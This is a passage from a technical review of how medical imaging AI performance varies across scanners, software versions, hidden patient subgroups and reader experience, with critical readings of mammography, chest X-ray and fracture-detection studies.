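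### A machine with a row in the table

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing an equipment row directly, in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran Google's mammography program on 115,973 examinations from five NHS screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Performance was "essentially consistent" across machines from Hologic, GE and Siemens, but it differed between two Hologic models. The program recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women examined on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of the 4,692 examined on the newer Selenia Dimensions. A single row for Hologic would have shown about 6.6%, because only 6% of the Hologic examinations came from the newer model.

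The team then ran the program at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting its output affect anyone's care. At the starting threshold it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the older data. The row for the Dimensions would have predicted the program's recall rate fairly well, while a row for all Hologic machines combined would have given little more than half the true figure.

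Nobody used the Dimensions row to set the threshold, so this was a forecast only in hindsight. Treating it as a forecast also assumes that the London sites had largely switched to the newer model. Kelly and colleagues list the new machines as one cause of the drift, alongside changes in the mix of cases and in the human readers' behaviour. The mix of cases could also have altered the program's own recall rate, though the readers' behaviour could not have.

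After about two weeks the team raised the threshold. Follow-up results were not yet available, so they set it by recall rate, aiming to keep the program's within two percentage points of the first reader's. The program then met that target at only one of the two services, where it recalled 6.7% of women. It recalled 10% at the other, and the first reader recalled 4.7% at both.

### A machine that nobody tested

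Mia, a commercial program, also recalled too many women when it read images from the Selenia Dimensions. Its developers had trained and tested it on images from several makers' machines, including the older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Dimensions before researchers ran it on 55,916 screening examinations from north-east Scotland. At the developer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Its AUROC was still 0.95, so it usually ranked women with cancer above women without it. Since both programs recalled too many women on the same newer machine, the machine is a more likely cause than something particular to London or Scotland.

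Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found the opposite error. They tested ProFound AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme. An executive at ProFound AI's manufacturer told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the programme also used a Philips machine. The team chose the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity over all the examinations, which was 23, and then chose a separate threshold for each machine in the same way.

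| Machine | Cancers | Women flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 77.1% |

With the shared threshold, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise (95% interval 48% to 81%), but the difference from Siemens is too large to be due to chance. The women's characteristics don't explain it either, because Blum and colleagues still found average scores about 10 points lower on the Philips machine after adjusting for age, breast density, family history and other factors.

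They conclude that the program performed poorly on Philips images even with a separate threshold. The evidence for this is weaker, and most of the failure came from the shared threshold. With its own threshold, Philips had the lowest sensitivity but also the highest specificity, 92.0% against 87.6% for Siemens and 83.1% for GE. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE, and with 35 cancers a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

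On the Dimensions, the existing thresholds produced far too many false alarms, while on the Philips machine the shared threshold missed cancers. A hospital with an untested machine therefore can't assume that errors will be false alarms rather than missed cancers.

### The same machine after a software update

The researchers in Scotland replaced Mia's preset threshold with one calculated for the local machines, and then noticed that the recall rate had jumped on four of the five units. The jumps came at different dates, and the image headers showed that each coincided with an upgrade of that unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from between 8% and 13% with the old software to between 24% and 39% with the new.

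This is better evidence of causation than most comparisons between scanners. The units stayed in the same screening service, and because their upgrades happened at different times, a change in the season or in the women attending is an unlikely explanation. The first human reader's sensitivity and specificity barely changed, so a hospital can't count on its radiologists to notice that an update has disrupted the AI's performance.

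A row labelled "Hologic Selenia Dimensions" would not have helped, because if the manufacturer had tested Mia on version 1.7, the recall rate in that row would have been about a third of the later rate. The researchers eventually set a separate threshold for each version, 0.27 and 0.43 on Mia's scale from 0 to 1. With these thresholds, Mia recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening.

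Goldring and colleagues recommend that analysts form subgroups by processing software and its settings, and that developers otherwise state clearly which subgroups a model is valid for. This is difficult in practice because some of the information may be stored in private image header fields that each manufacturer defines.

### Separating the scanner from the hospital

A subgroup table can show a difference between scanner brands that the scanners did not cause. Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers at one hospital and 75% at another, where tumours are smaller, and that scanner brand makes no difference. The two hospitals have equal numbers of cancers. If brand A scanners image 90% of the cancers at the first hospital and 10% at the second, and brand B scanners image the rest, the table will show a sensitivity of 88.5% for brand A and 76.5% for brand B.

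More data do not remove this problem. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested the program Vara on 1,017,208 examinations from ten Norwegian breast centres. Its AUROC was 0.927 on Siemens machines, 0.921 on Hologic, 0.900 on Philips and 0.895 on GE. These estimates are far more precise than those from the six-patient scanner rows in section 3. But all 71,087 Philips examinations came from one centre, so the effect of the machines cannot be separated from that of the centre. AUROC varied at least as much between centres, from 0.896 to 0.937, as between manufacturers. The same problem affects *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, which compared four programs on 112,621 mammograms from two NHS sites, one with Philips machines and one with GE.

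The simplest remedy is to compare scanners within a hospital that has both, provided that staff don't send sicker patients to one of them. Scanning the same patients on both machines is a stronger design and needs fewer patients. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers on one scanner and 80% on the other. By the formula in section 3, a study with different patients on each scanner needs about 400 people with cancer. If the same people are scanned on both, and the model finds 12% of the cancers only on the first scanner and 2% only on the second, about 110 people are enough. With X-rays and CT, however, a second scan means a second dose of radiation.

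Researchers can avoid that dose by keeping the raw data from one exposure and processing it with both versions of the software, if the manufacturer allows access. They can also scan a phantom, an object of known composition that stands in for a patient. Phantom scans show exactly how sharpness and noise differ between machines, but they can't show how many cancers a model will miss, because a model trained on images of patients may respond oddly to images of a phantom.

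Simulation degrades real images by computer. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) simulated lower doses for chest X-rays from CheXpert and faster scans for 501 brain tumour MRI examinations. They restored the images with three kinds of AI reconstruction, then applied diagnostic models they had trained on the undegraded originals. The same patients appeared in the original and reconstructed images, so differences between patients could not explain any change in the results.

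Overall performance was stable. A standard measure of image quality fell by about 9% for the X-rays and 26% for the MRI scans, but the average AUROC for 12 chest findings changed by only about 1%, and the Dice score for outlining tumours changed by at most 3%.

Subgroup gaps changed more. Wohlrapp and colleagues defined the gap as the difference between groups in sensitivity or in false-positive rate, whichever was larger. In the original images, it averaged 0.05 for sex, 0.07 for race and 0.17 for age. After reconstruction, the median change in the sex gap was a 24% increase. Across 36 combinations of chest X-ray finding and reconstruction method, the sex gap grew significantly in eight and never shrank significantly. The age gap grew significantly in four and shrank significantly in eight. Most changes were modest, though some reached five percentage points of sensitivity or specificity.

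Part of the increase in the sex gap may be an artefact of the measure, which ignores which group does better and can't fall below zero. A gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink, so random changes will tend to enlarge it. The MRI gaps showed no significant change, but the test set had only about 100 examinations. The X-ray simulation treated each chest X-ray as a CT slice, so it only approximates real low-dose radiography. Within those limits, a subgroup table made from the original images would have predicted overall AUROC well and correctly shown that age was a bigger problem than sex, but it would not have shown which gaps would grow.

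Studies that compare whole hospitals can't isolate the scanner in this way. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose brain MRI model, Neuro-JEPA, on 1.55 million scans from one New York health system, then adapted it to particular diagnoses at each hospital. Its AUROC was 5.3% to 9.5% higher than that of three rival models at the system's main hospitals, but only 1.6% to 8.5% higher at Massachusetts General Hospital. Huang and colleagues see the smaller lead as a sign that training on a single health system has limits. Unfamiliar scanners might be part of the reason, but the diagnostic labels also differed. The New York labels came from diagnostic codes and medication records, while a language model extracted the Massachusetts labels from radiology reports.

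### Body regions and kinds of lesion

Results by body region can look reassuring. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues, 2026) tested the Rayvolve AI suite on 21,581 X-rays from 52 centres in 20 countries. For injuries and other bone findings, AUROC was between 94.4% and 98.2% in all 17 body regions. It was between 96.7% and 97.7% in every age group, 97.0% in men and 97.6% in women. Across countries, it was at least 94.0% for bone findings and 93.8% for chest findings.

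AUROC was the main measure, but the tables also give sensitivity and specificity at the product's own thresholds, and these vary more. Ankles and knees have the same AUROC, 98.0%, and nearly the same sensitivity, but specificity, averaged over the bone findings, is 92.6% for ankles and 83.8% for knees. A clinic that mostly X-rays knees should expect more than twice as many false alarms per healthy image as one that mostly X-rays ankles.

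Some of the confidence intervals for different countries don't overlap, although Sultan and colleagues cite overlapping intervals as evidence of consistency. For chest findings, sensitivity was 91.6% in Italy (88.6% to 93.8%) and 98.0% in Spain (96.3% to 98.9%), so the program missed about four times as large a share of findings in Italy as in Spain. The difference would remain significant after correction for comparisons between all 190 pairs of countries, although the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats several findings on one image as independent.

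The sampling is also a concern because the share of positive bone findings was between 7.8% and 8.7% in all 20 countries. Caseloads at real hospitals differ far more, and even random samples from a single population would probably have varied more, since some countries supplied fewer than 200 bone X-rays. Someone may have selected the images to balance the countries. If so, the country rows show how the program performs on similar sets of images from different places, which is an easier test than taking patients as they arrive.

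The paper has no rows for equipment. It infers from the stable results across countries that the program works on different machines, but each country's images may come from several makers' machines, and a weak result on one make could disappear in the average, as it would have in Google's Hologic row. The paper also has no results for the skull, face or teeth, which the product doesn't support. Tuberculosis has its own row, with an AUROC of 96.4%, but most of the cases came from India, so the result is weak evidence of how well the program detects tuberculosis elsewhere. The experts who set the reference diagnoses saw only the X-rays, so a fracture visible only on CT counted as no fracture.

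At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with AZmed, the company that sells Rayvolve. Such ties are common in this field. Google employees, for example, wrote much of the NHS mammography study, which reported that its own program failed at the starting threshold. Company ties don't make the numbers wrong, but they make outside confirmation more valuable. The paper presents a larger evaluation, of 258,373 X-rays, as independent support, but the two papers share an author.

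The study is good evidence that Rayvolve will rank most bone and chest X-rays well at a new hospital. Its specificity figures also give a reasonable first guess at which body regions will produce the most false alarms, if the hospital uses the same settings. The study counted the program's "doubt" category as positive, and some hospitals switch that category off.

A subgroup defined by kind of lesion, such as "small tumours", has a sensitivity but no specificity or ordinary AUROC of its own, because healthy people have no lesion. The Norwegian study is large enough to estimate these sensitivities well. The table below, calculated from its published counts, shows the share of invasive cancers found by radiologists at screening that were among the 3% of all examinations with the highest AI scores.

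| Appearance on the mammogram | Cancers | In the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Mass with calcifications | 373 | 94% |
| Spiculated (spiky-edged) mass | 2,021 | 88% |
| Calcifications alone | 516 | 88% |
| Distorted tissue | 160 | 78% |
| Difference between the breasts (asymmetry) | 709 | 72% |
| Other mass | 819 | 71% |

A screening service could forecast overall sensitivity by applying the mix formula from section 2 to these rows and its own past records of cancer types. The forecast would apply only to cancers that radiologists can find. Of the 1,812 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, only 19% had been in the top 3%. The forecast would also depend on the machine, because software that sharpens or blurs edges may affect spiky masses and smooth ones differently. Hovda and colleagues did not test whether lesion types rank the same on each maker's machines.

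### Which equipment changes a table has forecast

A table row came close to the later result for only one equipment change, a switch in the NHS study to another machine model that the researchers had already tested. Even that match is retrospective and has other possible explanations. No row came close to the effect of a software update or an untested machine, and the errors in those cases were large. AUROC was much more stable than the recall rate, so a table that reports only AUROC by manufacturer leaves out what is most likely to change.

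A buyer should therefore ask for results at the product's threshold on the exact model and software version that the hospital uses, and treat anything else as untested. Some of the missing information is easy to get. A hospital can count how many women a program flags without knowing their diagnoses, and with 1,000 local examinations, a recall rate of 6% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. That would have been enough to reveal the excess recalls in London and Scotland and the suspiciously low 5% on the Swiss Philips machine, but not how many cancers the program was missing.

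## Experiments on subgroups that the records do not label

A hospital can ask for results on its own scanner because the records show which scanner took each image. Many other things that affect a model's accuracy are not recorded, so a subgroup table can't include them. Researchers have found hidden subgroups on which models do much worse than average. They have also reported some very large gaps that come mostly from how they formed the groups. None of the studies below tested whether a model that does poorly on a hidden subgroup at one hospital also does poorly on that subgroup at another.

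### Treated and untreated patients under one label

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it can kill if untreated. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A patient who has a drain is in little danger from the pneumothorax, but an X-ray dataset gives treated and untreated patients the same label.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined an existing model for the NIH chest X-ray collection that had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The AUROC was 0.94 for the 80% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without,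 which were the cases that most needed a diagnosis. The team called this problem hidden stratification, in which one label covers several kinds of case and the overall score mostly reflects the most common kind.

Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, reprints a longer version of the study that also gives sensitivities. At a threshold that clears half of the patients without a pneumothorax, the model flagged 94% of all pneumothoraces, 99% of those with a drain and 85% of those without. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would miss 15% of cases instead of 6%, even if nothing else changed. This is a mix shift between two subgroups, and a hospital could have forecast it with the formula in section 2 if the test data had recorded drains. (The overall figures fit the subgroup figures better if about 60% of the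 pneumothoraces had a drain, rather than 80%, but the gap between the subgroups doesn't depend on that share.)

The model may have learned to recognize the drain instead of the disease. But untreated pneumothoraces are often small, and radiologists commonly miss them too, so some of the gap would probably remain even if the model ignored drains.

Treatment is only one source of hidden subgroups. A hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures in the test set. To check whether chance could explain such differences, the team ran a similar experiment on everyday photographs, using broad labels that each covered five kinds of animal or object. Accuracy varied widely between the kinds within a label. When the team assigned the photographs to kinds at random, the variance in accuracy between kinds fell by 66% on average.

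An expert can find hidden subgroups by labelling every variety of a disease in advance, or by reviewing errors as the radiologist did. Labelling in advance is slow and covers only the varieties the expert thinks of, while a reviewer can overlook a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also used an algorithm to sort the pneumothorax images into clusters according to the model's internal features. In a cluster with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The same algorithm failed on bone X-rays. The model for those images was poor at detecting degenerative joint disease, but the disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, so a reviewer comparing the two would hardly have noticed the difference.

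### How a clustering algorithm finds subgroups

Later methods combine the diagnostic model's predictions with image features from a second network. In 2025, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, simplified one of these methods, called DOMINO. With a last step that the team added in 2026, it works as follows:

1. The analyst runs the diagnostic model on every image and keeps its prediction, such as a 70% chance of an enlarged heart.
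2. A second network turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and a standard statistical method shortens the list. The team used CLIP, which learned from ordinary pictures and their captions.
3. Using validation images, the algorithm forms a fixed number of clusters (15 in these experiments) so that the images in each one look alike and have similar predictions.
4. The algorithm assigns each image in a separate test set to the cluster it fits best. It doesn't need the diagnoses for this.
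5. The analyst scores the predictions in each cluster against the diagnoses, and tests whether the cluster differs from all the other images.
6. The analyst looks for recorded attributes that are unusually common in each cluster and uses them to describe it.

In step 3, the algorithm looks for the clusters that maximize

Σ<sub>i</sub> log Σ<sub>j</sub> P(*j*) × P(*z*<sub>i</sub> | *j*) × P(*ŷ*<sub>i</sub> | *j*)<sup>γ</sup>

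Here *j* is a cluster, *z*<sub>i</sub> is the list of features for image *i*, and *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the diagnostic model's prediction for it. The exponent γ controls how much weight the predictions get. For chest X-rays, the team set it to 10, which has the same effect as counting every prediction ten times. Raising γ produced larger gaps in accuracy between clusters, but beyond a certain point the clusters became much less coherent, so the team chose a value just before that point.

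### Fifteen subgroups of chest X-rays

The same team published a fuller test in 2026, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, using CheXpert Plus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. The team trained a model to recognize an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 images it had not seen. Its sensitivity was 0.47 and its specificity was 0.94. The 15 clusters contained between 223 and 4,354 test images each. The table compares these clusters with 17 subgroups the team defined from recorded attributes such as sex, age, race, body mass index (BMI) and other findings on the X-ray.

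| | 15 discovered clusters | 17 recorded subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Lowest AUROC | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy significantly different from other images | 11 | 8 |
| Sensitivity significantly different from other images | 7 | 6 |

The way staff had taken the image explained the clusters better than demographics did. Frontal and side views rarely shared a cluster. The two frontal projections, PA (X-rays enter through the patient's back) and AP (X-rays enter through the chest), rarely shared one either. Technicians generally use AP for patients who can't stand, as in the invented bedside example in section 2, and it makes the heart look larger. Tubes and other support devices were also associated with some clusters. Sex was mildly associated with five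 clusters, and the only racial or ethnic category with a significant association was Pacific Islander, in one cluster. Several clusters did not match anything in the records well.

The descriptions also depended on the second network. When the team replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, the gaps were about as large, but four clusters were associated with lung diseases, compared with none under CLIP.

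### How much of the gap the method creates

If an algorithm forms clusters partly from a model's predictions, some clusters will have extreme sensitivity and specificity even when the model does no worse on any particular kind of patient. Suppose an analyst splits images into those that an imperfect model flagged and those it did not. Sensitivity will be 1 and specificity 0 among the flagged images, and the reverse among the rest, no matter which patients the model serves badly.

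Cluster A5 has the highest sensitivity, 0.98, and a specificity of 0.02, so it consists almost entirely of images the model flagged. Its accuracy of 0.61, the lowest of any cluster, is therefore close to its PPV. The model's overall scores imply that about 15% of all patients had an enlarged heart and that its overall PPV was about 58%, so its flags were about as reliable in A5 as they were overall.

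A5 was also the only cluster whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images, at 0.67 against 0.86 for the whole test set. AUROC has the advantage of not depending on the threshold or on prevalence, but choosing images with high scores lowers it too, by removing the easy comparisons between diseased patients with high scores and healthy patients with low ones.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect is. If scores follow bell curves of equal width in diseased and healthy patients, a model with an overall AUROC of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.94 has an AUROC of about 0.69 among the images it flags and about 0.79 among those it clears. Given its margin of error of 0.03, A5's AUROC is about what one would expect of any collection of flagged images. A11, a cluster that the model mostly cleared, had an AUROC of 0.79. With BiomedCLIP, the team again found a cluster with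 an accuracy of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.67, but this isn't independent confirmation because the predictions were the same.

The most extreme result in the 2025 paper probably has the same explanation. Bissoto and colleagues found a cluster of skin lesions on which the model's accuracy was only 5%. It contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have called at least 680 of the harmless ones malignant. They had set γ to 50 in that experiment, and the algorithm had in effect grouped the model's false positives together.

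Leaving the predictions out doesn't solve the problem if the features come from a model trained to make the same diagnosis, because those features contain much of the same information. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) clustered skin lesions by such features and reported that the model was less reliable in clusters with more malignant lesions. They measured reliability with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for malignant, 0 for benign). Lower scores are better. Predicting a cluster's malignancy rate, *p*, for every lesion in it would give a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). The last column below gives this figure for the six clusters that contained malignant lesions.

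| Malignant lesions in the cluster | Model's Brier score | Brier score from the rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 13.7% | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| 18.6% | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 27.3% | 0.176 | 0.198 |
| 36.4% | 0.226 | 0.231 |
| 66.4% | 0.196 | 0.223 |

The two columns of scores are close, so the differences between clusters mostly reflect how common malignancy was in each. These differences are poor evidence that the model had a particular weakness in any cluster.

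Masroor and colleagues trained models to perform evenly across the clusters. With the best of seven training methods, this gave an average AUROC gap of 0.067 between recorded groups, such as age bands and skin types, compared with 0.082 from training on the recorded groups directly. They also proved that if each recorded group consists of whole clusters, the loss in a recorded group can't exceed the loss in the worst cluster. But every cluster of skin lesions included both men and women, so the proof gives no guarantee for either sex.

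### Findings that do not depend on the predictions

These objections do not apply to the difference between AP and PA images, because the projection is in the records and an analyst can score it without clustering. The enlarged-heart model had a sensitivity of 0.59 (±0.05) on PA images and 0.46 (±0.02) on AP images, while specificity was almost the same. A table limited to sex, age and race would not have shown this difference. Clustering can therefore help an analyst decide which recorded attributes to put in the subgroup table, even if the clusters' scores are misleading.

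The method also passed a test with known answers. The team added two marks to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and placed each on 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the healthy ones in the training data. Without labels for the marks, the algorithm separated images with neither mark, either mark alone and both marks. An analyst who knew about only one mark would have greatly underestimated the gap in accuracy. Real hidden features may be harder to find, because the team designed these marks to have a strong effect on the model.

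In a more realistic case, the team inspected a cluster called A10 and found that many of its images showed pacemakers. They retrained the model to do better on A10, then checked it on 200 test images that other researchers had annotated for pacemakers. The average of sensitivity and specificity on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The team had kept the pacemaker labels out of training, so the test was fair, but a gain of three points on so few images could easily be due to chance.

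Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped chest X-rays without using the diagnostic model's predictions. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into patterns from coarse to fine, and measured how strong the patterns were at each scale. Then they clustered the images with similar profiles. These profiles capture properties such as sharpness and noise.

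They also compared each set of clusters with random clusters of the same sizes and the same proportions of diseased patients. This is a better comparison than recorded attributes because it shows how much AUROC would vary by chance. AUROC varied more between the real clusters than between the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much. This held for three findings and three kinds of network, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. However, they had pooled images from four collections, and sharpness and noise differ between hospitals. Some of the clusters may have only separated the hospitals, in which case a table with a row for each site would have shown the same thing.

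A cluster's description can mislead even when its score is right. The 2026 paper describes one cluster, A0, where sensitivity was 0.10, as men with a high BMI, and suggests that clinicians themselves assess such patients. But it also reports a sensitivity of 0.47 for all patients with a BMI over 40 and 0.48 for all men, close to the overall figure. Men with a high BMI are unusually common in A0, but that doesn't mean the model misses enlarged hearts in most such men. A hospital that followed the description could spend time reviewing many patients for whom the model works as well as it does for anyone else.

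### Whether a discovered subgroup forecasts failure elsewhere

To test a forecast, researchers would have to find subgroups at one hospital, keep the definitions fixed and score the same subgroups at another. The SHIFT test does something different, because it needs outcomes from both hospitals to find subgroups in which performance has already declined. The studies of chest drains, the 15 X-ray clusters and the skin lesion clusters each used training and test images from the same collection, so they provide no evidence about a new setting. Three other studies used data from new settings, but none scored the same subgroup in both the original and the new setting.

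AFISP comes from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. It searches health records for combinations of attributes, so its subgroups are hidden only in the sense that nobody had thought to list them. It has four steps:

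1. From 91 attributes, including age, sex, more than 80 illnesses and the circumstances of admission, it estimates the model's expected loss for each patient.
2. It ranks patients by expected loss and finds the largest group of the worst ones on which the model falls below a minimum AUROC. The team set the minimum at 0.944, the score of a baseline model, and the group came to about 10% of patients.
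3. It learns simple rules, with up to three attributes each, that distinguish this group from everyone else.
4. It keeps the rules that define a subgroup with an AUROC significantly below the minimum, after correcting for the number of tests.

The overall AUROC was 0.986 across the 60,998 hospital stays in the evaluation data. AFISP found 13 subgroups, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.93. The lowest, 0.81 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.84), was for 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups were defined by two or more attributes, so a table with one attribute per row would not have included them. An exhaustive search of 34,716 subgroups found 748 with poor performance, including all 13, but many of these contained largely the same patients under different descriptions.

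Part of the drop in AUROC is expected, because several of these subgroups contain only seriously ill patients, who are harder to tell apart than a mix of healthy and very sick patients. But when Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with more patients from the subgroup where it performed worst, its AUROC there rose, so the original model could have done better.

They had trained the model at one of five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network and evaluated it on patients from all five, so the study includes a real but modest shift. But they pooled the five hospitals and used the same patients both to find the subgroups and to score them. As section 3 explained, subgroups chosen for their bad results tend to look better on retesting, although the largest gaps here are too big for chance to explain. They could have used the same data to test whether subgroups predict failure at other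 hospitals, by finding them at the training hospital and scoring them separately at the other four. They note that they had no data from outside the network to validate the subgroups.

In the AFISP evaluation, AUROC was 0.919 in the 5% of patients with the highest expected loss, which indicates how badly the model might do at a hospital where all patients resembled them. This worst-case estimate covers only changes in the mix of patients, so it does not account for a new scanner, a different way of recording illnesses or a kind of patient missing from the evaluation data.

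*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method for hospitals that lack the necessary records. CAPRA trains networks to infer attributes such as age band and image quality from the images, then uses a small set of images with full records to correct the inferred probabilities. An analyst can then score a model separately for each estimated age band or level of image quality. On standard retinal photographs, the inferred groups agreed with the most important recorded attribute for 83% of images. On chest X-rays, they agreed for 70.5%, which was lower than for a rival method.

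They tested CAPRA under a shift by training a model to grade diabetic eye disease on standard retinal photographs, then running it on photographs from a handheld camera. The full version of CAPRA, unlike a simpler version, gives extra weight in training to groups on which the model performs poorly. The table gives both versions' results in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each of the three disease grades.

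| | Balanced accuracy, standard | Accuracy in the worst group, standard | Balanced accuracy, handheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler version | 81.6 | 72.9 | 66.8 |
| Full version | 80.2 | 71.1 | 69.1 |

The results include no subgroup scores on the handheld images, so they can't support Li and colleagues' argument that the full version preserves information about subgroups better when the camera changes. Overall performance fell by about 15 points for the simpler version and 11 for the full one. The version with the better worst-group score on standard photographs had lower balanced accuracy on the handheld images, although the differences between versions in the table are small compared with their margins of error. The full version had a clearer lead on the handheld images in macro-F1, another overall measure, at 60.8% against 52.6%.

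The attribute with the largest gap also differed by image type. It was age for the retinal photographs and the lesion's position on the body for the skin images. An analyst therefore can't assume that an attribute that mattered for one product will matter for another.

Halimi and colleagues came closest to comparing a hidden subgroup across hospitals. They trained models on CheXpert and tested them on the Boston, NIH and PadChest collections, separately measuring performance on images whose mix of coarse and fine detail was too unusual to fit any sizeable cluster. In the Boston and NIH collections, the models were worse at detecting fluid around the lungs and atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in these unusual images. In PadChest, they were better at detecting both in the unusual images, so a forecast based on the Boston results would have been wrong. This isn't a strict test, because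 the team formed new clusters in each collection, so "unusual" meant something different in each, and the groups of unusual images were probably small.

The method with 15 clusters would allow a stricter test, because step 4 can assign another hospital's images to the existing clusters without diagnoses. An analyst could count the images in each cluster, use the mix formula to forecast the overall score, and later collect diagnoses to check whether each cluster's score had held. The main difficulty would be equipment, because the clusters depend heavily on how staff took the image. A new scanner or software version might move similar patients into different clusters, or produce images that fit none of them. A subgroup that a person can recognize avoids this problem. For example, a radiologist at any hospital can identify patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain, whatever the scanner,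 and score the model on them.

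## Reader studies: whether user experience predicts who is helped or misled

Most of the results so far came from scoring a model by itself. In practice, a clinician usually sees the output and decides how to use it, and the same output can correct one clinician's mistake and lead another to abandon a correct diagnosis. In ultrasound and colonoscopy, the user's skill also determines which images the model receives. Validation therefore tests the user as well as the model, and a subgroup table may need rows for users as well as patients (the FDA asks for them "when relevant" in its draft).

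Less experienced users often gain more from correct output, and wrong output usually misleads them more. But these findings are averages from small studies, and years of experience poorly predict how a particular user will respond.

### How a reader study works

A typical reader study has five steps:

1. Investigators collect cases whose true diagnosis they know. They usually include far more disease than a clinic would see, so that they need fewer cases.
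2. They recruit readers and record each one's experience.
3. Each reader interprets every case twice, once with the AI output and once without, several weeks apart so that the reader forgets the cases. In a good design, each session mixes assisted and unassisted cases, so that practice doesn't favour either.
4. The investigators compute each reader's sensitivity and specificity in both conditions. The difference is the effect of the AI on that reader.
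5. They average the effects within each experience group.

The effect depends on how readers combine their own judgement with the model's. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers, a radiologist detects 80%, and their misses are unrelated. If the radiologist flags every cancer that she or the model detects, the combined detection rate is 98%. If she flags only those that both detect, it is 72%. The model's detection rate is 90% in both cases, so a table of results for the model alone can't show what its users will achieve.

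### Who gains more on average

*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies in which clinicians looked for fractures with and without AI. With AI, sensitivity rose from 73% to 87%, and specificity hardly changed. Sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points for junior clinicians (95% interval 14 to 28) and by 10 for senior clinicians (−2 to 23). Clinicians counted as senior if they were board-certified specialists or had more than five years of practice.

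Zhang and colleagues report that junior readers gained significantly more than senior readers, but the published intervals imply a difference of 11 points with an interval of about −3 to 25 (*P* ≈ 0.13), which is not significant. The heterogeneity statistics also imply that the junior estimate comes from five datasets and the senior estimate from three. Junior readers probably do gain more at this task, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests.

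The gains also varied between studies by more than chance would explain. By the standard formula, the true gain for juniors in a new study would probably fall between about −1 and 43 points, which is the relevant range for a hospital. The equivalent range for seniors is too wide to be useful because it rests on three datasets. Many of the studies also used artificial mixes of cases, some with equal numbers of broken and unbroken bones.

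Some groups gained less partly because they had less room to improve. Unassisted sensitivity ranged from 46% to 93% across the datasets, and a group that already finds 93% of fractures can gain at most seven percentage points.

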